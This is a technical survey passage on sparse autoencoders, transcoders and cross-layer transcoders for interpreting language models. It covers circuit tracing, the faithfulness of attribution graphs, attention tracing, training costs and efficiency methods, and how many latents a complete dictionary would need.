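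Imitating the computation may also help find the right features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model whose MLP has 8,192 known features, and gives each SAE and transcoder the same number of latents. The SAEs could have learned the correct dictionary, since every MLP output was a sparse sum of fixed directions, but the transcoders did better on every measure in every configuration. A likely reason is that an SAE receives its target as input and needs only some sparse code for it, while a transcoder must also learn which inputs activate each feature.

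Transcoders have a weakness of their own. With 32 active latents, a small change to the input can change the output along at most 32 directions, whereas a real MLP can respond along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_d\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_e x + b_e) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_d$$

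The matrix W_skip handles whatever part of the MLP is simply linear, leaving the latents to handle the rest. The group compared this "skip transcoder" with a plain one and with an SAE trained on the MLP's output. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active:

| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing score (%) | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Detection score (%) | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
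| Rise in prediction loss (%) | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. Description scores are weak evidence because random models can also score well on them, but here both methods used the same trained model. Absorption was about as common as in SAEs, which is expected because both have the same sparsity constraint. The skip path also makes a full explanation harder, because it moves part of the computation into a dense matrix that has no latents to label. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting it to later work.

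### Features that span several layers

The residual stream carries information forward, so one feature can be present in many layers. Separate SAEs then learn it again and again. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a single dictionary for several layers at once:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^\ell x^\ell + b_e\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^\ell = W_d^\ell f + b_d^\ell$$

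The crosscoder's reconstruction loss sums the errors over all layers. Each latent has one activation but a different direction in each layer, so a researcher can follow one feature through the model. A researcher can also use this design to compare two models by summing over models instead of layers. But this crosscoder takes its input from early and late layers together, so it can show that a feature persists across layers without showing how the model computes it.

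A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the two ideas. A latent in layer ℓ takes its input only from the residual stream at that layer, but it can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$f^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell, i} \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i^\ell\|\,f_i^\ell\big)$$

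Here y^ℓ is the real MLP output, and d_i^ℓ is all of a latent's directions joined into one vector. The tanh function levels off for large values, which makes the penalty closer to a count of active latents. The constant c sets how soon the function levels off.

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is meant for cases where several consecutive layers strengthen the same feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. With a CLT, latents in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

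| Method | Input | Target | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One activation | The same activation | Superposition |
| End-to-end SAE | One activation | The model's predictions | Latents for things later layers ignore |
| Transcoder | An MLP's input | That MLP's output | Nonlinear neurons between latents |
| Skip transcoder | An MLP's input | That MLP's output | Too few directions of response |
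| Crosscoder | Several layers | The same layers | One feature learned many times |
| Cross-layer transcoder | One layer's residual stream | MLP outputs from that layer on | Long chains of similar latents |

### Circuit tracing

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used CLTs to trace how a model produces a particular next token. They trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on a small 18-layer model, and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. The largest CLT for the small model had an L0 of 88 and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

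Swapping all the MLPs for the CLT gives a "replacement model". Its attention layers work as usual, but each layer receives the accumulated errors of the layers before it. To exclude easy prompts, the group tested the 18-layer model's replacement only on prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The group gives no such figure for Haiku. Agreement depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts for a few memory tasks.

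Fifty percent is too low for studying the original model, so the group builds a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the CLT's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back as constants. They also hold constant the normalization scaling factors and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The result matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that input. The added errors guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the latents are right.

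The only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions, so effects between latents simply add up. The group draws them as an "attribution graph". Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where w sums the connection strengths over every linear route from s to t, including routes through attention. Adding the edges into a latent gives its value before the activation function. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the group prunes it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar latents by hand. Splitting makes this necessary: they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single latent was active on all twelve.

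For "36+59=", the graph showed Haiku using parallel routes. One computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, while others estimated the size of the sum. Together they produced 95. To test this, the group reversed the latents for "ends in 6" in the real model. The model then answered 98, with the right tens digit but the wrong last digit, as the graph predicts. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph had identified the right route but did not fully explain it.

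Error nodes represent what the CLT leaves unexplained. They influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a path can't be traced back past them. In one case, Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the group couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An auditor would most want an explanation for unusual text like this.

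In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, based on their own judgement rather than a score. The published case studies come from these successes, and even in them the circuits cover only part of what the model did. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

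Each graph covers only one prompt, while a map of the model's computation would need connections that hold for all prompts. The CLT's weights seem to provide these, but because millions of latents share the residual stream, two latents that never fire together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out many of these meaningless connections by giving more weight to pairs that are often active together. This also hides real connections, because a latent that suppresses another will rarely fire at the same time. In Haiku, for example, familiar names suppress the "can't answer" latents, which the standard graph then leaves out because they are inactive.

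### The right output by the wrong route

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, whereas a transcoder implies a method by which the model turns an input into an output. The model may use a different method even when the transcoder predicts every output accurately. A dictionary is mechanistically faithful if it produces its outputs in the same way as the model.

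Olah's example is a small network that replaces every input coordinate with its absolute value, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns these neurons. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and outputs p. This is sparser, because one latent fires on p instead of three, but the network does not treat p specially. The same pressure toward sparsity merges "red" and "triangle" in an SAE.

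The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the real network, raising the first coordinate of p by 0.1 raises only the first output. A latent such as ReLU(p · x − 2), which outputs p, raises all three. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated cheaply with random vectors v:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|_2^2$$

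The memorized latent disappeared. He calls this result preliminary and doesn't recommend matching a real MLP's Jacobian perfectly, because superposition itself should add small, meaningless effects to it.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from latents that closely match a single neuron, and the other latents reached only about 0.05 on their own. Superposition may explain some of the mismatch, and the test covers only small changes to the input. Still, the other latents barely predict how the MLP responds to a small change, so it is hard to see how most of them could describe what it does.

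CLTs can also go wrong by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a two-layer network built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table in which four latents detected the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and four more detected cases where one XOR is false.

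The sparsity penalty encourages using one latent for both steps. If a latent already writes a vector of length 1 in one layer, writing another of length 1 in the next layer raises the length of its joined vector from 1 to √2 (about 1.41). Using a separate latent for the second step would bring the total length to 2. The tanh further reduces the added penalty for reusing the latent.

Evidence from real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues found that in a CLT for GPT-2 Small, L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders trained the same way had a similar L0 in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution from single-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

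One reader of an early version objected that using a different method from the original model matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two models could both multiply perfectly while using different methods, and told another reader that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task. Which view is right depends on what the tool is used for. A shortcut that always gives the right answer would be enough to predict a model's behaviour, but a tool that removes the intermediate steps can't show whether the model reasons through them or has memorized its answers.

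Ameisen and colleagues had noticed the problem too. In the Copenhagen example, single-layer transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's graph did not show this. The researchers also changed latents in both the local replacement model and the real model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over further layers. Larger CLTs were no more faithful by this test, and there were signs that they were slightly less so. A bigger dictionary can therefore reduce reconstruction error without bringing the graph closer to the model's mechanism.

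Changes to training may help more. Shabalin and Piotrowski started each latent's detector at a neuron's direction instead of a random one. Most latents stayed close to a neuron, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. A reader tried a different CLT penalty on Qwen 3, which summed the lengths layer by layer, and saw little change in how L0 varied between layers.

### Attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the graphs simple, but it leaves out why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". In the graph, an edge from the earlier "Sally" accounts for this, but the graph doesn't show how the model picked out that word, which is the interesting part. For multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly shows the letter B being copied but not how the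 model recognized B as the right answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this gap four months later. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head scores how relevant an earlier token (the key) is to the current one (the query). Before the scores are normalized, this is a product of the two activations and a fixed matrix. If SAEs describe both activations as sums of latents, the score splits into pairs:

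$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i^{\,q} f_j^{\,k}\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \text{terms for baselines and errors}$$

A large term means that latent i on the current token and latent j on the earlier token together draw the head's attention. In the example, "name of an aunt or uncle" latents did this on both tokens. When the group removed the latent from the earlier "Sally" in the relevant heads (3–10% of all heads), Haiku suggested common names for aunts instead. For multiple-choice questions, "correct answer" latents drew attention to the right option, and moving them to another option changed Haiku's answer.

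The method doesn't yet explain attention completely. If each token has a hundred active latents, a single head has 10,000 pairs of latents for every two tokens. Tokens also compete for attention, so a full explanation has to cover why a head ignored the other tokens. And error nodes hid how the model computed the "correct answer" latents. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few interpretable subspaces in which queries and keys match.

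The group also had to identify which heads carried each edge. The number of possible routes through heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the group placed an SAE on the residual stream at every layer to break the routes into single steps. They had also tried transcoder-like replacements for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer. Going back to SAEs let them see which heads mattered, but they lost the linear connections through the MLPs that had made transcoders attractive.

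## What does training cost, and how can it be cut?

Circuit tracing needs a dictionary at every layer, so it takes roughly as many times the compute of training one SAE as there are layers. The compute for each SAE depends on the size of its two matrices, the encoder and the decoder. If activations have d dimensions and the dictionary has m latents, each matrix has dm weights, so the SAE has about 2dm parameters.

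Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, split a training step into six large computations. Two produce the latents and the reconstruction. The other four work out how to change the encoder, the decoder, the latents and the baseline vector. In a dense SAE, which does all the arithmetic even for latents that are off, each computation takes about one multiplication and one addition per entry of a d × m matrix. Training on T tokens therefore takes

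$$6 \times 2dm \times T = 12\,dmT \text{ operations.}$$

Running the language model to get the activations also takes about two operations per model parameter per token. Storing them takes d numbers per token for each layer.

Llama-3.1-8B is a mid-sized open model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Here is the cost of one SAE with 32 times as many latents as dimensions, trained on 8 billion tokens:

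| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 2 × 4,096 × 131,072 | 1.07 billion |
| Training the SAE | 12 × 4,096 × 131,072 × 8 billion | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Running the model | 2 × 8 billion × 8 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Storing one layer's activations | 2 bytes × 4,096 × 8 billion | 66 terabytes |

Running the language model to collect activations takes more than twice as much computation as training a single SAE. But one run yields activations for every layer, and training an SAE on each of the 32 layers takes 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, about 13 times as many as the run.

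Bigger dictionaries also need more text. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows with the dictionary size m, roughly as m^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and m^0.65 for GPT-4. Since the compute per token is proportional to m, fully training a dictionary ten times as large takes 40 to 45 times as much compute. They expect the trend in tokens to break eventually, because otherwise each latent would have almost no examples to learn from.

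### What the public suites cost

The best-documented case is Google's first suite of SAEs, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), trained on the Gemma 2 models. It has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Training them used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, which was about 3 × 10²³ operations. The suite therefore took over a thousand times as much compute as the Llama SAE in the example.

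The SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on 4 billion tokens each, those with about a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The largest therefore had 64 times as many latents as the smallest but only four times as much text. Based on Gao's exponents, the largest would need 12 to 15 times as much text as the smallest, so they may be undertrained, although those exponents come from other models and a different SAE design.

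Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a 131,072-latent SAE in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. An SAE is so shallow that reading activations from disk can limit training speed. A single SAE on Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB of activations per second. The group stored about 20 pebibytes of activations in total. They calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them once more.

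Universities rarely have that much disk space. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) instead generated activations as needed, shuffled them in a buffer and discarded them after use. A single A100 GPU can then train an SAE on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the language model has to run again for every dictionary size. The suite has 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers at two dictionary sizes. By the formula above, they have about 172 billion parameters in total, more than 20 times as many as the model.

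Gemma Scope 2, from McDougall and colleagues, is even larger. The biggest of its five Gemma 3 models has 62 layers and 5,376 dimensions, so a set of residual-stream SAEs, one per layer with 262,144 latents each, has about 175 billion parameters in total. The suite includes this set at two sparsity levels, as well as transcoders and SAEs on the attention and MLP outputs.

Alibaba's June 2026 suite for the Qwen3 chat models is smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs and 5, 7 or 9 billion tokens, depending on the model. The dictionaries have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The suite covers only the first nine layers of the largest model, Qwen3-8B. The paper gives no running time, so the total cost is unknown.

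Describing the latents automatically can cost thousands of dollars on top of the cost of training. This expense grows with the number of latents, even if training was cheap.

### Skipping the zeros

If 64 of 131,072 latents are active, 99.95% of the numbers that enter the decoder are zero, but a dense SAE still multiplies them. Gao's group wrote sparse kernels, low-level GPU routines that fetch only the dictionary directions of the active latents. The same method works for the gradients, because inactive latents receive no gradient under TopK.

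The exception is the encoder's forward pass, which has to compute every latent to find the strongest ones. The operation count therefore falls from 12dm to a little over 2dm per token, a sixfold saving at most. The real speedup depends on the hardware, since GPUs are better at large regular multiplications than at fetching scattered columns. The saving doesn't reduce quality, because sparse kernels don't change what the SAE learns.

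Gao's kernels matter even more for cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, in which a latent can write to many layers. The decoder then has a matrix for every pair of layers, so the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues used a variant of these kernels to make that growth roughly linear. The number of parameters still grows quadratically, and they had to split the decoder across many devices. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Their crosscoders cover only four layers of each model.

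### Switch SAEs

Mudide and colleagues attacked the remaining step, the dense encoder. They borrowed an idea from mixture-of-experts language models, which use only part of the network for each token. A Switch SAE consists of N small SAEs, called experts, and a router that picks one of them for each activation:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_r(x - b_r)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = p_i(x)\,E_i(x - b_d) + b_d$$

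Here i is the expert with the highest probability and E_i is its output. Multiplying by p_i gives the router a gradient. An extra loss term penalizes sending unequal numbers of activations to the experts. If the experts have m latents in total, each token passes through only m/N of them, and the compute per token falls from 12dm to about 12dm/N.

On GPT-2 Small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. Adding experts kept improving the results, because it added latents without increasing the compute per token.

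For a fixed number of latents, though, Switch SAEs did worse than TopK SAEs, probably because their experts duplicate features. A feature such as the past tense can appear in text on any subject, so several experts need their own copy. In Switch SAEs, 5–10% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent in the dictionary, compared with essentially none in TopK SAEs.

The loss in quality was small in the residual stream and larger elsewhere. These are the shares of prediction loss recovered with 8 experts and the same number of latents in both designs:

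| Model and position | TopK | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, residual stream | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, residual stream | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, attention output | 0.938 | 0.848 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8, MLP output | 0.868 | 0.801 |

This measure inflates scores on the residual stream, but explained variance shows the same pattern. Mudide and colleagues found the latents about as easy to describe as TopK's. They didn't test whether duplicates make it harder to steer a model or trace circuits. Duplicates probably do, because switching off one copy of a latent does nothing on tokens that go to another expert.

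### Sharing and reusing dictionaries

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, since each layer only adds to the residual stream. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, therefore trained one SAE per group of layers. They measured the average angle between each pair of layers' activations, then merged the most similar layers step by step. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept the layers within each group reasonably similar. During training, each token's activation came from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

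If running the model takes A operations and training one SAE takes B, the total for L layers falls from A + LB to A + GB, where G is the number of groups. The tests used three Pythia models and a billion tokens per SAE. The operation counts below are in units of 10¹⁸.

| Model | Layers | Groups | One SAE per layer | One SAE per group | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.77 | 42.5% |
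| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 | 2.21 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 | 5.77 | 53.7% |

With grouped SAEs, explained variance fell by about 1.5 percentage points, and descriptions were about as accurate as before. A fairer comparison is with smaller SAEs on every layer, trained with the same total compute. On Pythia-1B, the grouped SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller ones. Grouping also cuts the number of latents that need descriptions. The largest model tested had a billion parameters, so the same grouping may not work for a model with 100 layers.

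Another option is to reuse an SAE on a related model instead of training a new one. When He and colleagues applied their Llama SAEs to the chat version of the same model without further training, only the SAEs for the last layer clearly got worse. With the larger SAE for layer 15 in place, prediction loss rose by 0.090 on chat text, compared with 0.162 for the original model on ordinary text, but they warn that chat text may be easier to predict from imperfectly reconstructed activations. Reuse worked less well on longer documents. By the end of 8,192-token texts, reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the 1,024-token texts used in training.

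McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for the Gemma 3 chat models by starting with the base models' SAEs and continuing training on the chat models' own responses. They report that training converged faster, and researchers can compare the old and new latents one by one.

They did something similar for crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, building each from latents of single-layer SAEs. Joining the dictionaries directly repeated the same concept once for each layer, so they went through the layers in order and, whenever they picked a latent, excluded its closest match in each later layer. To keep training stable, they also started with a high L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

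### Training on a narrow domain

Someone who cares only about one domain, such as biology or computer security, doesn't need a dictionary for everything. To get a narrower one, they could continue training a general SAE on text from the domain, train a small SAE on that text from scratch, or train a small SAE to reconstruct only what the general one misses. In the third case, the small SAE's target is the general SAE's error, x − x̂, and the final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs.

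A comparison on Gemma 2B used textbooks, with 1–10 million tokens for each subject. The small SAEs had twice as many latents as the activation had dimensions. The formula gives about 10¹⁵ operations for training one on 10 million tokens, roughly 50,000 times fewer than in the Llama example. This estimate excludes training the general SAE, which the first and third methods need.

Continued training and the SAE trained from scratch preserved the model's predictions slightly better, but continued training barely changed what made each latent fire, so the latents' old descriptions still applied. The SAE trained on the errors found latents that were rarer in ordinary web text and less like those in the general dictionary. In a blind comparison, two raters judged its latents more specific to mathematics or biology than those of the SAE trained from scratch.

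The third method is the most promising for an auditor, because a general SAE is likely to lack the rare latents. But the textbook results are only a small test of it. A large collection of genuine deception by language models is harder to obtain than textbooks, and an auditor would have to know in advance which domain to collect.

### Lower precision

The methods so far reduce the number of operations. Memory is a separate limit, because training has to store much more than the SAE's weights. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. In full precision, the weight and the two averages take 32 bits each, or 12 bytes per parameter. Storing the weight in 16 bits and each average in 8 reduces this to 4 bytes.

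In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire compares eleven combinations of numerical precision for training SAEs on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. On Gemma with 262,144 latents, using 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages cut peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and made each training step 1.41 times as fast.

The standard tests showed no damage. With 32,768 latents, probing scores over 113 tasks changed by −0.0027 on Gemma and −0.0015 on Qwen, less than the differences between full-precision runs with different random seeds. RAVEL, the latent-swapping test from SAEBench, also showed no clear difference. Only 4-bit averages lowered the probing scores on both models.

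The team then tried a harder test. The first token of a text has an unusually large activation, about 14 times the normal length in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. They had left these tokens out of training, as researchers often do, so they could check how well each SAE coped with inputs far larger than those it had learned from. These are the errors on Gemma, relative to a full-precision SAE:

| Precision of the running averages | Relative error on first tokens |
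|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.0 |
| 16-bit | 1.2 |
| 8-bit integers | 23.5 |
| 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 2.1 |
| 4-bit integers | 24.4 |
| 8-bit floating point | 65.7 |

The damage comes from the 8-bit averages, since 16-bit weights do no harm. Stochastic rounding prevents most of it. Suppose an average should rise by a tenth of the smallest step that 8 bits can express. Ordinary rounding discards the change every time, so the average never moves. Stochastic rounding raises it by a full step with a probability of one in ten, so the expected change is correct. This needs no extra memory and made training steps only 1.6% slower.

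The 23-fold increase doesn't show that low precision loses rare concepts. The failure concerns unusually large activations, and the increase on Qwen was smaller, at 5.6-fold. On another group of excluded tokens, whose activations were smaller than normal, every combination did about as well as full precision. Full-precision SAEs also have higher error on first tokens, and the gap widens as dictionaries grow, from 2.8 times their ordinary error with 32,768 latents to 17 times with 131,072. The more worrying result is that 113 probing tasks failed to detect such a large difference.

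Low precision caused a different problem in JumpReLU SAEs. With the same settings, L0 was 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages, and 86 with stochastic rounding added. Rounding was erasing most of the small updates to the thresholds, and this was not visible in the training loss. Keeping full-precision averages for only the thresholds brought L0 back close to its full-precision value, though this result comes from one short run. The fix takes almost no memory because thresholds are a tiny part of the SAE.

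To reach larger dictionaries, the team also stopped storing the biggest intermediate results, the pre-activations. In an SAE with a million latents, a batch of 4,096 tokens has over 4 billion of them, which take up 17 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The program computes them in blocks and recomputes a block whenever it needs that block again. With 524,288 latents, this cut memory use from 44.6 to 22.9 GiB but made each step take 39% longer.

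The team used both methods to train an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on a single H100 GPU that also held Gemma-2-2B. The run needed 56.5 GiB of memory and wouldn't have fitted in full precision. It lasted only 200 steps, or about 800,000 tokens, so it shows that an SAE of this size fits on one GPU but not whether it would be any good. At 0.78 seconds per step, training on the 16 billion tokens that Gemma Scope used for this size would take 35 days.

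### Combining the savings

Most of these methods save compute or memory in different ways, so in principle their gains multiply. Sparse kernels cut the number of operations per weight, Switch SAEs cut the number of weights per token, grouping cuts the number of SAEs, and low precision cuts the bytes per number. Goodfire measured only low precision together with recomputation, and found that their memory savings combine.

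None of them makes the language model cheaper to run, however. For SAEs on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with the same settings as before, the formula gives these totals in units of 10²¹ operations:

| Method | Running the model | Training the SAEs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.13 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| Sparse kernels, at best | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Sparse kernels and 8 experts | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

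Together, the two methods cut the compute needed to train the SAEs by a factor of 48, but they cut the whole project's compute by a factor of only 11. Running the language model accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining compute. Further savings would have to come from using fewer tokens or from storing activations and sharing them between projects.

The methods also differ in how they affect rare features. Sparse kernels and recomputation do the same calculation as before, so they have no effect on rare features. Switch SAEs use some latents for copies of common features, which leaves fewer for rare ones unless the dictionary grows to compensate. Grouping divides the training text among several layers. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens appears about 100 times in a billion-token run, but an SAE trained on a group of four layers sees it only about 25 times at each layer.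 This matters a good deal for a concept that exists in only one layer, but little for one that looks alike in all four. Neither Mudide and colleagues nor Ghilardi and colleagues tested rare features separately, and average reconstruction error would barely change if those features were lost.

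## How large would a complete dictionary be, and what would it leave out?

To cost a complete map, we need to know roughly how many latents it would take. The most detailed public evidence for a large model comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized production model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on its residual stream, all at the middle layer:

| Latents | Dead | Alive |
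|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Each SAE had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance. The group counted dead latents on only 10 million tokens, so some of those counted as dead in the largest dictionary may just be rare. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but, by this count, only about 11 times as many live ones.

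Some latents respond to quite abstract concepts. One fires on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. Another fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and on photographs of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

To measure coverage, the group looked for latents for particular concepts. They gave the model a prompt that named the concept and had Sonnet describe the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

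Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby counterpart in the smallest dictionary. Some of the extra latents instead divided concepts the smallest dictionary already covered. It had one latent for San Francisco, while the 4-million dictionary had two and the 34-million dictionary had eleven.

### The frequency rule

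Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. The group checked 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

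Templeton and colleagues suggest a link with Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If an SAE learns concepts in order of frequency, a dictionary ten times as large includes concepts ten times as rare.

The rule comes from concepts that a single word can name, because the group measured frequency by searching for the word, which wouldn't work for a concept like "hiding a mistake". The SAEs' training text also resembled Sonnet's, so we can't tell whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in Sonnet's. If it depends on the SAEs' text, researchers could find a rare concept by adding more text about it, as the experiments with biology and mathematics textbooks suggest.

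The group had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has and didn't know how to tell when they had found them all. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short, even for the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. Anthropic's dictionaries had not grown by the following year, when the largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents to cover the whole model.

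### What a billion latents would cost

Suppose we want latents for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens, in a model whose activations have 10,000 dimensions. The frequency rule then calls for a billion live latents. If we train on a trillion tokens, each of the rarest concepts appears about a thousand times. The formula for a dense SAE gives

$$12 \times 10^4 \times 10^9 \times 10^{12} = 1.2 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations per layer.}$$

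A reasonable guess is that training an SAE with a billion latents would take a trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens. If the number of tokens needed grows with dictionary size to the power 0.65, as they measured, a billion latents would need about 0.6 trillion. If every latent needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues assume, they would need 2.5 trillion.

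AI companies rarely publish how much compute they use to train their largest models, but training takes about six operations per parameter per token. One layer's dictionary would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would also be enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Such a model would be just over the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

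For a model with 100 layers, the totals are:

| Method | One layer | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Sparse kernels, at best | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Sparse kernels and 8 experts | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |

With dense training, a full set would take about a hundred times as much compute as the model in the example, which supports the expectation of Templeton and colleagues. The largest training runs of 2026 may be several times bigger than that example, but the ratio would still be in the tens. The bottom row is more encouraging, at about twice the model's compute, but it assumes that the experts don't use latents on duplicate features, and in practice they do.

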